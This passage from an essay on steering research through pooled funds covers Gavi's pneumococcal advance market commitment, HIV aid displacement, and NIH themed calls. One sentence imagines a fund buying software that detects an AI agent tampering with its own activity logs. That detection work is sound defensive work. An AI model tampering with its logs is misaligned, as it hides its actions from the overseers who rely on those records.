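Most of this evidence shows a correlation between sponsors and topics, which could arise if companies chose scientists who were already working on what they wanted. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that studies disagree about whether industry ties distort academic agendas. Surveys can miss outside influence because researchers may not notice it in their own choices. Studies that look only at direct payments miss any influence a company has on scientists it has never paid.

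Fabbri's colleague Lisa Bero recommended that researchers disclose a sponsor's role in choosing the research question, and that governments and others fund more independent research. A pooled fund could supply some of that money, but only if contributing companies, such as the AI companies that give to safety funds, cannot veto questions about their own products. Bero's advice on disclosure also applies to pooled funds, because a list of contributors does not show who suggested or opposed a call for proposals.

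### Would the work exist without the donor?

The best defence of a dominant donor is that the work it funds might not exist otherwise. Before the Gates Foundation became involved, drug companies had no financial reason to develop malaria products for poor children, and nobody had made a human vaccine against a parasite. The Honolulu Advertiser reported in 2006 that the foundation had given nearly US$500 million to the Malaria Vaccine Initiative and other groups to change this. According to WHO, 25 countries had introduced malaria vaccines by early 2026, the vaccines reach more than 10 million children a year, and child mortality in the pilot countries had fallen by 13%. We can't know from these results what other funders would have done, but they suggest that malaria vaccine research was worth funding.

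The spending figures also support this defence. The foundation's US$1.2 billion over about eight years comes to about US$150 million a year, far more than the field's US$84 million a year in the 1990s, even after allowing for inflation. Even if every other funder had abandoned malaria research when the foundation arrived, the field would have had more money than before. Some displacement may have occurred, but it could have cancelled the gain only if other funders would otherwise have greatly increased their spending.

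The defence is weaker for governments that earmark. Winters and Sridhar note that trust funds do not tend to increase the total that governments give to the World Bank, so a government that moves money from the core budget to its own trust fund changes what the Bank can do without giving it more money. Philanthropy might also discourage governments from giving. Vivek N.D. argues in *Philanthrocapitalism will not save the World Health Organisation* that governments feel less obliged to contribute when private donors meet WHO's needs. He offers no figures, and member states have recently raised their dues, although partly in response to a financial crisis.

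A pooled fund usually has to decide whether to accept a large donor's conditions, and the answer depends on whether they change how the other donors' money is spent. Suppose a fund has US$60 million and would spend US$10 million of it on subject X. A new donor offers US$40 million if X gets half of the combined US$100 million. X then gets US$50 million, and all other subjects keep the US$50 million they would have had anyway. If the donor demands 70% for X, the other subjects get only US$30 million. The fund's total still grows, but the condition moves US$20 million of the other donors' money from those subjects to X.

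Even the first offer may do some harm, because scientists, reviewers and managers are scarce too. If X can suddenly pay for five times as much work, it may attract them from the other subjects. Sridhar and Woods feared that earmarked money in global health could draw experts to the diseases donors favoured and leave too few people who knew about the rest.

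## Funds that buy products: Gavi and the Global Fund

Funds that buy health products, such as Gavi and the Global Fund, can influence research by promising to buy the products that result. Economists call this "pull" funding, whereas "push" funding, such as a research grant, pays for the work whether or not it succeeds.

Drug companies have long been reluctant to develop vaccines for poor countries because they expect low returns, according to Snyder, Begor and Berndt (2011), in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*. Poverty is one reason. Another is that a company has to pay for research and a factory before it negotiates a price, and by then the buyer has the stronger position. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, call this the hold-up problem. For example, a factory might cost US$400 million and make 30 million doses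 a year for ten years, at a further US$2 a dose. Once the factory is built, the company is better off selling at US$2.10 a dose than not selling, even though it would recover only US$30 million of the US$400 million. A company that expects this will build a smaller factory, or may not develop the vaccine at all.

In an advance market commitment, donors promise to add to the price of any vaccine that meets a technical standard, as long as the company keeps its own price close to the cost of production. They make this promise before the company invests, and they pay almost nothing if nobody produces such a vaccine. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed the idea in 2004 for diseases such as malaria, for which a vaccine was still a long way off.

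### The pneumococcal commitment

Donors first tried the idea on a much easier target, pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The WHO estimated in 2007 that it was killing more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries. Kremer and colleagues describe how the scheme worked.

1. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged US$1.5 billion.
2. In 2009 Gavi launched the scheme for 73 countries. It offered companies ten-year supply contracts with a maximum price of US$3.50 a dose, towards which the countries paid a contribution.
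3. Gavi expected these countries to need 200 million doses a year. A company that committed to supply X million doses a year earned X/200 of the US$1.5 billion, which it received as an extra payment on its first sales.
4. In 2010 Gavi asked for 60 million doses a year. GSK and Pfizer each committed to 30 million, which earned each of them 30/200 of the fund, or US$225 million.
5. Gavi asked for more doses in later rounds, and the two companies expanded their commitments to match. By 2020 the price had fallen to US$2.90.

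If donors offered a fixed subsidy on each dose, a company with no competitors could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly. The third step avoids this by tying the payment to capacity, so a company that built half the capacity would get half the money. The company in the earlier example, selling 300 million doses at US$3.50, would earn US$450 million above its production costs and another US$225 million from the fund, easily enough to pay for the factory.

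Some activists objected that US$3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues replied that the donors needed a price at which companies would take part, and that children would die if the offer was too low. They calculated that US$3.50 was a better offer than US$2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk of refusal, although that figure depended on how donors would have used the savings. They conceded that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less, since both kept supplying at US$2.90.

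By 2016 the companies were supplying more than 160 million doses a year, enough for over 50 million children, and 60 of the 73 countries were using the vaccine. By 2018 nearly half the children in Gavi countries were getting the full course, a higher proportion than elsewhere. Most of the rest missed out because India, the largest of these countries, started late and ran only a limited programme.

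### Whether the commitment changed research

The commitment probably changed research little, because companies had already done most of it. Before donors made the pledge, a vaccine against the strains common in rich countries was on sale, and vaccines covering the strains in developing countries were in late clinical trials.

Kremer and colleagues, who helped to design the scheme, acknowledge that they "lack a valid counterfactual", since nobody knows whether or when the vaccines would have appeared without the commitment, or at what price. They estimate that the vaccine cost only US$83 for each disability-adjusted life year it saved, and argue that the scheme was therefore worthwhile if there was even a small chance that it brought the vaccine to children sooner. This is a good argument for having tried the scheme, but it doesn't show that children did get the vaccine sooner because of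 it.

Kremer and colleagues' best evidence is a comparison with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi supported purchases of that vaccine over a similar period without an advance commitment. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine, and shortages were less severe. They calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine.

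The comparison uses only one other vaccine, which Kremer and colleagues chose from six candidates. They gave sensible reasons for ruling out the rest, but the two vaccines may have spread at different speeds because of differences in their makers, production problems or demand. *Unjournal Evals*, which summarises outside reviews of the paper, suggests further checks on the estimates. In any case, the comparison measures how quickly children got vaccines that companies had already developed.

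The commitment is more likely to have affected research on the third vaccine to qualify. Its maker, the Serum Institute of India, entered the scheme in 2019, reportedly offering the vaccine at US$2 a dose. Gavi still had US$262 million left in the fund, and Kremer and colleagues think that holding money back may have encouraged the company to enter. But the Serum Institute had also received substantial push funding, so the vaccine can't be credited to the commitment alone.

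Politics may explain why donors chose a vaccine that was nearly ready. Kremer and colleagues point out that a company with a product close to market has more reason to lobby than one with an early idea, and a politician may have left office before a distant target produces anything. They believe a more distant target might bring larger benefits, and suggest launching several commitments together so that quick successes win support for slower projects. If they are right about the politics, a fund that buys products will tend to choose problems on which scientists have already made good progress, and which are less likely to lack research than factories and buyers.

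A commitment for a distant target would also need different terms. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) uses a formal model to show that the best design depends heavily on how far development has gone. Sharing the fund among several suppliers, as Gavi did, encourages competition and protects against shortages. But if nobody has developed the vaccine yet, sharing the fund reduces the reward for being first.

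### Gavi's Vaccine Investment Strategy

Gavi holds a review every five years to choose which other vaccines to support. Gavi's *Vaccine Investment Strategy* describes the latest review, which took about 18 months and ended in June 2024. A committee of outside experts and representatives of Gavi's partners advised the staff throughout.

1. Gavi and WHO listed vaccines that mattered to poor countries and that they expected regulators to license by 2030. The board approved the list and the criteria for judging it.
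2. The staff compared the vaccines on weighted criteria such as health impact, cost and ease of delivery, and the board approved a shortlist.
3. The staff wrote a detailed case for each vaccine on the shortlist, and the board took a final decision.

The first step excludes diseases for which no vaccine is close to ready. The review can therefore help keep a vaccine in development, but it gives scientists little reason to start work on a new one.

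Gavi's board approved vaccines against tuberculosis, group B streptococcus and dengue "in principle", along with emergency stockpiles for hepatitis E and mpox. This is a much weaker promise than the pneumococcal commitment, because when a vaccine becomes available, the staff must check that their assumptions still hold and ask the board again. The package was to cost about US$57 million in 2026–30, none of it for buying tuberculosis or group B streptococcus vaccines. About US$24 million was for monitoring and for studies of how to use the vaccines, such as whether older teenagers would accept one against tuberculosis. Gavi pays for this research directly, but the US$24 million is about 0.2% of its five-year budget of roughly US$10 billion.

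Gavi's staff thought even a weak promise was useful. In *Vaccine Investment Strategy 2024* (2024), they warned the board that manufacturers might abandon some vaccines without an early sign of interest. The table gives the paper's estimates for the poorest countries from 2026 to 2040, which can be used to check which vaccines got that sign.

| Vaccine | Deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented (US$) | Board's decision |
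|---|---|---|---|
| Group B streptococcus | 193,000–376,000 | 6,000–7,000 | Approved in principle |
| Tuberculosis | 201,000–230,000 | 10,000–19,000 | Approved in principle |
| Shigella | 17,000–44,000 | 45,000–58,000 | Studies only |
| Dengue | 388–447 | 67,000–134,000 | Approved in principle, if data from Africa support it |

The two vaccines with the largest estimated benefits both won approval. But a vaccine against shigella, a major cause of diarrhoea, had much larger estimated benefits than the dengue vaccine and got only a programme of studies. Members of the committee that advises the board doubted that countries would want to add it to a crowded infant schedule. On dengue, representatives of poor countries pointed to growing outbreaks, and the estimate may be low partly because the disease has been measured so little in Africa.

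Dengue vaccines were also further along in development than shigella vaccines, and companies already had two licensed. The committee agreed that a signal from Gavi mattered for keeping shigella vaccines in development, yet it recommended the weaker signal for them. The decision was defensible, since a purchaser should care whether anyone will use the product, but it gave less encouragement to shigella research, which needed it more.

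A group of donors led by Norway opposed approving the dengue and group B streptococcus vaccines. The committee recorded their objection, but the board approved both. Donors on Gavi's board can evidently be overruled, at least when they disagree with one another.

Manufacturers also have to consider whether Gavi's board will follow through on its decisions. In 2018 the board approved six new vaccine programmes for 2021–25. In December 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, it paused or delayed funding for three of them: rabies, a dose of hepatitis B vaccine at birth, and boosters against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Gavi launched the boosters in December 2023 and the other two in June 2024. A company that had expanded its factory because of the 2018 decision would have had to wait years for the orders.

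Another of the 2018 approvals was for a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a leading cause of pneumonia in infants, though no suitable product existed at the time. The first RSV vaccine for pregnant women met WHO's standards in March 2025, and the board opened funding for it that July, according to Gavi (2025). One would expect this sequence if the signal had worked, but RSV also makes many infants in rich countries ill, so companies had a market for the vaccine without Gavi.

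### The Global Fund's three diseases

The Global Fund covers three diseases and leaves much of the planning within them to the countries that receive its money. In each country, a committee of officials, community groups and people affected by the diseases prepares a proposal, independent experts review it, and the board makes the final decision. A country can ask for more mosquito nets and fewer drugs, but not for a programme on another disease, such as diabetes.

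Countries have some freedom to use the money for more than the listed diseases. *How countries cope with competing demands and expectations* mentions that Malawi used Global Fund money to strengthen its health workforce. Nurses who test patients for HIV can also treat other illnesses. Even so, a fixed list of diseases becomes less suitable as needs change. *'Show me the money'* (Carroll, Ruzgar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of deaths in low-income countries from causes other than communicable diseases rose from 51% in 2009 to 62% in 2019.

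Country committees choose mainly among known treatments, so their proposals rarely create new research questions. The fund's history is more useful for studying displacement, because money for HIV grew extremely fast after 2000 and people working on other diseases complained that this growth came at their expense.

### Whether HIV money displaced other health aid

Jeremy Shiffman, a political scientist, examined this complaint in several papers from 2006 to 2009. He compared donors' commitments to HIV with their commitments to other infectious diseases, population programmes and health systems, using a database from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In 2008 he reported that funding for other health problems had grown only modestly or had fallen relative to HIV funding. He concluded that HIV funding might have caused funding for health systems and population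 programmes to stagnate, but might also have helped some other priorities. His figures could not separate the effect of HIV funding from the effects of other changes.

Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011), in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, tried to separate the two with a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other factors fixed. Using data on aid that donors had actually paid to 44 countries between 1991 and 2007, they tested whether more HIV money for a country in a given year went with less money for malaria, tuberculosis, health systems or everything else, in that year or the next. They controlled for national income, lasting differences between countries, worldwide changes from year to year, and the previous year's funding.

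The study measured dollars instead of shares because a disease's share of funding can fall without any loss of money. For example, if HIV funding doubles and malaria funding grows by a tenth, malaria's share of the total falls.

| Type of aid | Estimated change after a 1% rise in HIV money to the same country |
|---|---|
| Health systems | 0.09% less in the same year |
| Malaria | 11% less in the following year |
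| Tuberculosis | No detectable change |
| All other health aid | No detectable change |

The result for health systems is believable and small. On this estimate, a country whose HIV money doubled would receive about 6% less for its health system than it otherwise would have. The lack of an effect on tuberculosis funding also makes sense, because people with HIV are much more likely to develop tuberculosis, which gives donors a reason to fund the two together.

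The malaria result is too large to believe. It implies that a country whose HIV money rose by 10% would lose nearly two-thirds of its malaria money a year later, and that a doubling would remove almost all of it. HIV money grew many times over in this period, so malaria aid should have disappeared from the countries that received most of the increase. Lordan and colleagues found similar figures when they changed the control variables, and an even larger one (19%) in the 29 countries with the most malaria, but these checks used similar models and would not reveal a fault common to all of them. They also found that both effects disappeared in countries with little HIV. That is reasonable, since donors there had less reason to switch, but it does not make the size of the malaria estimate more plausible.

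Other evidence suggests that HIV increased total health aid. *Investment in HIV/AIDS programs* (Yu, Souteyrand and colleagues, 2008) reports that worldwide AIDS funding grew from US$260 million in 1996 to nearly US$10 billion in 2007, and that support for controlling other infectious diseases was also rising. The main exception was aid for population and reproductive health, which was US$890 million in 1992 and US$887 million in 2005, after adjusting for inflation.

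US health aid followed a similar pattern. Between 1995 and 2007, the share of the government's health aid going to health systems fell from 42% to 4%, while the share going to HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases rose from 10% to 65%. But Carroll and colleagues found no significant trend in the dollar amount going to health systems from 1995 to 2019, when the median was US$615 million a year. Most of the HIV money appears to have been added to existing US aid. We can't tell whether health systems would have received some of the increase if HIV had attracted less attention.

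Both the data on health aid and officials' impressions of it are unreliable. *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non- HIV priority services in Zambia* notes that HIV's share of all health aid in 2007 was either 23% or 47%, depending on the source. In *How countries cope with competing demands and expectations*, many national officials said that HIV money was crowding out other priorities, but spending figures did not confirm it. Resentment was strongest in Burkina Faso, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Ghana, where HIV spending was lowest relative to total health spending.

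Other services can suffer even if donors don't cut their budgets. In *HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed the delivery of different...*, Grépin (2012) studied sub-Saharan Africa from 2003 to 2010 and found that HIV aid reduced childhood immunisation in some countries, especially those with the fewest health workers per person. It may have improved some maternal services, such as blood tests during pregnancy. A clinic with two nurses can't run a large new HIV programme without taking time from something else.

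On this evidence, HIV money mostly added to total funding, with smaller losses for health systems and for services that needed the same staff. That supports the steering argument's premise that other funders will not withdraw by the same amount. But the figures combine Global Fund money with much larger sums from single governments, especially the United States, so they show what happens when donors favour one disease, whether or not they pool their money. They also cover treatment and prevention rather than research, where displacement may work differently.

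### What happened when the United States withdrew from Gavi

At Gavi's fundraising event in June 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the US would stop supporting Gavi. Gavi raised between US$9.5 billion and US$10.5 billion at the event for 2026–30, short of its target of at least US$11.9 billion, according to Devex's *Gavi's board tasked with strategy shift in light of $3B funding gap*. The next month, facing an estimated shortfall of US$3 billion, the board decided to slow some vaccination programmes.

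Gavi's board still went ahead with the RSV vaccine and a stockpile of mpox vaccine. It saved money partly by withdrawing some help for countries introducing new vaccines and by allowing fewer exceptions to the rule that countries share the cost of malaria vaccines, according to Devex's *A $3B funding shortfall leaves Gavi’s board trying to fill the gaps*. Some of the cuts therefore affected newer vaccines, including several that children in poor countries had waited longest to get.

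In December 2025 the board also shifted decisions about priorities to countries by assigning nearly 90% of the money for buying vaccines to national budgets. Gavi (2025) promised that countries would have "full control" over how to use these budgets. The new strategy raised support for countries in conflict or crisis by 15%, within a total budget of US$10 billion, according to Health Policy Watch's *Gavi Cuts Staff and Support to WHO and UNICEF*.

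Giving countries control may bring spending closer to local needs, which donors and experts in Geneva can misjudge. It could also weaken the effect on research. A manufacturer deciding whether to develop a shigella vaccine now has to predict what dozens of health ministries will buy with limited budgets, when it once had to predict only one board's decision. Many ministries may prefer cheaper vaccines they already know.

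New donors can also change a fund's priorities. Gavi has since announced that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, will give up to US$214 million for its malaria vaccine programme. The money should help a programme whose terms the board had tightened, but one donor chose where it would go. A fund that has lost a major donor's money is also in a poor position to refuse conditions. Gavi's experience suggests this, since it made a commitment on vaccine preservatives before the United States released money.

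The United States did pledge to the Global Fund, but the fund's latest round still fell about 30% short of its target. The fund covers the same three diseases as before, so countries will have to leave more out of their proposals. Neither fund's experience yet shows whether a smaller budget makes manufacturers cancel research, and it may take years to find out.

### What a promise to buy needs

Donors could promise to buy a vaccine because they could say in advance what it had to do, and a clinical trial could show whether it did. Some AI safety tools might also be specified and tested this way. For example, a fund could offer to pay for software that detects when an AI agent tampers with its own activity logs. The contract might require the software to catch 95% of cases in tests its makers had never seen, with no more than one false alarm per thousand ordinary tasks.

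Such a contract would be harder to write than one for a vaccine. AI systems change within months, so a company could meet a standard set two years earlier with a tool that no longer worked on current systems. Kremer and colleagues recommend making countries pay part of the price of a novel vaccine, because countries will refuse to pay for one that passes its tests but does not meet their needs. A fund for AI tools could similarly pay only when AI companies or government testers chose to use the tool and paid part of its cost.

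The pneumococcal scheme is also weaker evidence for software than it first appears. It seems to have encouraged companies to build factories, but copying software costs almost nothing. A promise to buy an AI safety tool would have to encourage the research itself. Kremer and Glennerster originally hoped purchase promises would do this, but the pneumococcal scheme hardly tested it.

A fund cannot write a purchase contract for open-ended research. Researchers trying to explain why deep learning works don't know what a successful answer will look like, and they may have nothing to sell when they find one. They also need salaries while they work, so a fund that wants more of this research has to pay for it with grants.

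## Whether researchers change subject when the money does

The steering argument holds only if researchers follow money to new subjects and other funders do not withdraw by the same amount. Economists and sociologists have studied how researchers respond, mostly in biomedicine and energy, but they know much less about how other funders respond.

### What it costs to change subject

A virologist who has worked on dengue for fifteen years would have to learn the methods of bacteriology to answer a call for research on antibiotic resistance, and catch up with rivals who already know them. She might also need new equipment, and Myers (2020) notes in the appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* that a single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs more than US$100,000. Her reputation would also help her less in the new field, where the reviewers have never read her papers.

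Changing discipline seems to put people at a disadvantage even early in their careers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) studies people who applied to doctoral programmes outside their previous discipline. They were less likely to get in, and those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage in admissions. These applicants had no laboratory or scientific reputation to give up, so the disadvantage probably comes partly from missing training and evaluators' doubts.

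Scientists do change topics when keeping their current one makes funding harder to get. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) found that as relations between the US and China worsened, American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues had more trouble getting funded and were more likely to change topics. Changing topics appeared to reduce the loss of funding, although the scientists who managed it may have been more adaptable to begin with. A new pooled fund can attract scientists to a topic by offering money, but it doesn't pressure them to leave their current one, because it doesn't affect their existing grants.

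### Relabelling

Researchers can change a grant application much more easily than their research. A group that studies how bacteria stick to surfaces can answer a call for proposals on antibiotic resistance by pointing out that resistant infections often grow on medical implants. This is true, and the experiments may well be useful, but the group was going to do them anyway. The fund will count this as a new project on resistance, and the group can spend its other money on whatever it likes.

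The description of a project can change even when the research does not, as recent grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) show. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) examines NIH grants that continued after reviews in 2025 but whose public summaries lost the names of minority populations. In the following year's records, only 3 of 200 such projects named the population, compared with 444 of 496 projects whose summaries had stayed the same. After politicians attacked NIH grants on sexual behaviour in 2003, some scientists reported removing such names from later summaries themselves. Official counts of research on these populations can therefore fall without any change in the research. A themed call gives applicants the opposite incentive, to mention the theme, and could produce an equally misleading rise in the count.

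Anyone testing whether a funding call worked should therefore look at what scientists publish, preferably all of it. Papers are harder to relabel than applications, but an author can still add a sentence about antibiotic resistance to an introduction.

### What it took at the NIH

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, made the best-known attempt to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change subject. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, usually lets scientists propose their own subjects. It also issues "requests for applications", which typically set aside US$2–3 million for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. NIH staff told Myers that they used these calls to fill "portfolio gaps", or areas where the agency had no active grants, and to respond to requests from Congress. The calls are therefore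 a reasonable test of what a fund for neglected problems might achieve.

Myers first needed a measure of distance between a scientist's past work and a call. He used a formula that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. The similarity of two texts a and b is

Sim(a, b) = Σ (wⱼₐ × wⱼᵦ), with wⱼₓ = λⱼₓ × √(1/fⱼ),

where the sum runs over all topics j, λ is larger when text x uses the topic more often, and f is how common the topic is in the literature as a whole. Each of the two weights contains √(1/f), so a shared topic counts in proportion to 1/f. If one topic appears in one text in a thousand and another in one in a hundred, sharing the rarer topic counts ten times as much. Two papers about Zika virus therefore score as much more alike than two papers that merely both use mice.

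He then worked in three steps.

1. He scored each scientist's earlier publications against the stated objectives of each call. For those who applied, he also scored their earlier publications against their new application, to see how far they had actually moved. He used the relationship between the two scores to estimate how far each potential applicant would have had to move.
2. He modelled the decision to apply. In the model, a scientist weighs the money on offer and the number of likely competitors against the costs of entering, which grow with distance.
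3. He compared how strongly distance put scientists off with how strongly money attracted them. This gave the amount of money that would make up for a given distance.

Myers found that it took a fourfold increase in expected funding to get a scientist to change subject by one standard deviation. He put the increase at US$1 million a year in the abstract of an earlier version, which is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

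One standard deviation is not a big change. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Using the same animals, a dengue vaccine would be a close next project, and a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be one standard deviation further away. By his estimate, the scientist would need about four times as much expected funding to be as happy with the HIV-related project as with the dengue one. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers 2019), a summary for a general audience, puts the price of a 30% change at roughly US$4 million, more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant.

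Whether scientists applied for a grant depended much more on how similar the call was to their past work than on its budget. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile.

A fund does not have to pay these prices for every project, because most of the scientists who answer a call already work on something close to its subject and need little persuading. A badly neglected problem may have few such scientists, and the fund will then have to pay much more to attract people whose work is less related.

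Myers also tested the effect of winning by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years, so the money seems to have drawn scientists away from their usual work only temporarily. It may still have been good value, because Myers calculated that the extra cost of themed research might be more than offset by the higher productivity of the scientists who applied for it.

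The price is inferred from who applied, since nobody offered the same scientist different sums to change direction. It could also be too low if some applicants borrowed the language of the call but planned to carry on as before, because their applications would look further from their past work than their research really was.

Myers noticed that almost no large funder pays scientists just to change their laboratory's focus. Grants nearly always pay for results. A fund that wanted to attract researchers from other fields could offer a year's salary and some equipment before expecting any papers.

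### Winners and losers of themed calls elsewhere

Newer studies disagree about how much the grant itself matters. *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) examines calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research by comparing the later publications of winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants moved toward the subject of the call more than non-applicants did, but rejected applicants moved at about the same rate as winners.

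This result has two possible explanations. Writing an application may give people ideas and collaborators that they keep after a rejection, in which case a call redirects many more scientists than it funds. Or the applicants were already moving toward the subject, in which case the call may have changed nothing. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to settle which explanation is correct. Either way, the rejected applicants made the shift without the foundation's money. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023), an earlier version of the study by Mancuso and Broström, covers 21 calls from 2011 to 2018 and reports that the lack of a shift was especially striking among male and junior winners. The finding for junior winners is surprising if younger scientists are supposed to be the easiest to redirect.

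*Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* (Madsen and Nielsen, 2024) compared winners of themed grants in Britain with similar winners of grants for subjects of their own choosing, in a sample of 10,475 people in physics, engineering and bioscience. The study grouped papers into topics by which papers cited one another, because citations are harder to manipulate than wording. Winners of themed grants changed their interests more, but both groups tended to drift back when the funding ended. This agrees with what Myers found at the NIH.

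RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, a study of Norwegian and Swiss funders, found no clear evidence that themed grants led to larger changes of topic than open ones. Papers that acknowledged a themed grant did have a more distinctive focus, but the same scientists' work as a whole changed only gradually, and about as much as the work of scientists with open grants. A funder that examined only the papers it had paid for would have overestimated its influence. The themed project may have been a sideline, or the scientists may have acknowledged the grant in whichever of their papers fitted it best.

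The most encouraging result for the steering argument comes from American energy research. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists who won grants from the Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation moved closer to the subject of the grant than similar scientists who had not won. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency that deliberately recruits scientists who are new to clean energy. General calls from the National Science Foundation moved scientists less. The winners may have differed from the scientists they were matched with in ways that publications do not show, such as already wanting to work on energy. Still, the gap between ARPA-E and the general calls suggests that the design of a call affects how far scientists move.

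However, *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that moving researchers from familiar areas into new ones could lead to less influential work. It cites an earlier conclusion that the best way to promote a subject is to support the people already working on it. That advice is sensible where a subject has enough specialists who lack money, but a fund that follows it in a subject with hardly any specialists will run out of people to support.

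All these studies concern single funders, so they test how researchers respond to a call for proposals, but not whether pooling improves the response. Scientists have little reason to care how many donors fund a call, unless a pool can offer more money or last longer. A pooled fund such as WHO's tropical disease research programme could check this by following its rejected applicants, as Mancuso and Broström did.

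### People who enter a subject, or stay in science

Studies that follow individual grant winners miss anyone who enters a subject for the first time and anyone who would have left science without a grant. Other studies examine the subject or the supply of scientists.

In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, Hegde and Sampat (2015) studied lobbying by patients' groups for NIH money. Their study covered 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008, according to NYU Stern, and found that lobbying affected NIH grants. Some of the influence seems to have come through Congress, because diseases that Congress mentioned often became the subject of themed calls. Lobbying also tended to be heavier for diseases with a larger burden and better scientific prospects, according to Myers's account of their work, so it may have directed some money well. But a laboratory that studies a protein involved in three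 rare diseases could name whichever one Congress had mentioned, and the data would show a shift even if the laboratory's research stayed the same.

Grants can matter most when scientists have almost no other funding. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the financier George Soros funded grants for more than 28,000 Soviet scientists. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2017) compared scientists just above and just below the eligibility formula's cut-off. For these scientists, the grants more than doubled publications and made them significantly more likely to stay in science.

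This study has the strongest design of the group, because scientists so close to the cut-off should be nearly alike. But Ganguli measured how much they published, not whether they changed subject. The grants kept people working during a collapse in science funding, and she contrasts her results with other evidence that grants have negligible effects. Her findings are most relevant to a neglected field whose few specialists are about to leave for lack of money. A fund could do a lot of good there without persuading anyone to change direction.

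Dugoua, Gerarden, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?*, studied how funding affects which technologies new researchers work on. Each year the US Department of Energy requests a budget for each technology, such as solar or nuclear power, and Congress usually grants a different amount. The team predicted what Congress would grant from the department's request and from which parties were in power. They treated the unexplained part as close to random and compared it with the number of doctoral dissertations on each technology. A 10% increase in accumulated funding raised the number of dissertations by about 2–4%, at a cost of US$3–6 million for each extra dissertation. That figure overstates the cost of a dissertation, because the money also paid for other research.

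These were preliminary conference results. The method assumes that Congress is no better than the department at predicting which technologies are about to succeed. Dugoua and colleagues also identified energy dissertations by energy terms in their titles and abstracts, so a student who added "solar" to an abstract on materials would count as a new energy researcher.

### How much other funders withdraw

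Even when a pool brings in new researchers, the subject gains less than it appears to if other funders leave. A university, for example, may stop paying for a laboratory that now has outside money. But other funders may also join in, because they see a grant from a respected fund as a sign that a group is worth supporting.

The evidence on research funders is thin, but it does not suggest that they withdraw on a large scale when another funder gives more. *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found signs that each additional doctoral student on government funding led to about one additional doctorate. If universities, companies and foundations had responded by supporting fewer students, the total would have grown by less. But government support for doctoral students is an established system that other funders have learned to build on, and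 they could respond differently to a new fund for one neglected subject.

ITIF's *ARPA-E* (2017), a think-tank report, argues that the agency's money adds to private funding instead of replacing it. Companies with ARPA-E grants raised more private capital than other new clean-energy companies. The grants may have attracted investors, or ARPA-E may have picked companies that investors already liked. ITIF was arguing against a proposal to abolish the agency, and its evidence concerns start-ups, not scientists.

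If rejected applicants in the Swedish case worked on the subject anyway, other funders must have paid for at least some of that work. They might have paid for the winners' work too, in which case the foundation's grants saved them money.

In medicine, industry is the largest potential source of displacement. Cabral, Gardenghi and colleagues (2025) report in *Healthcare Innovation Across the Racial Divide* that American drug companies spend nearly US$100 billion a year on research and development, compared with about US$50 billion for biomedical research at the NIH. They describe limited systematic evidence on how the companies and the NIH divide their money among diseases. But companies spend little on problems that are neglected because nobody can profit from them, so they have little to withdraw.

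### A calculation of net new work

In the earlier example of three donors, a pool that filled gaps sent US$61.5 million to the neglected problem N. Suppose that 30% of this only replaces money that other funders withdraw, and that 20% of the rest pays for relabelled work. In millions of dollars,

61.5 × (1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.20) = 61.5 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 34.4.

Displacement accounts for US$18.5 million of the grant money and relabelling for another US$8.6 million, which leaves 56% for new work on N. The displacement and relabelling rates are assumptions, and the table shows how much the result depends on them.

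| Share displaced | 20% of the rest relabelled | 50% relabelled | 80% relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.3 | 27.7 | 11.1 |
| 30% | 34.4 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| 50% | 24.6 | 15.4 | 6.2 |

No study of themed calls measures relabelling directly. If the pessimistic reading of the Swedish results is right, most of the money went to scientists who were already moving toward the subject, and a fund would belong in the right-hand column. The ARPA-E results give some reason to hope it would belong in the left-hand column.

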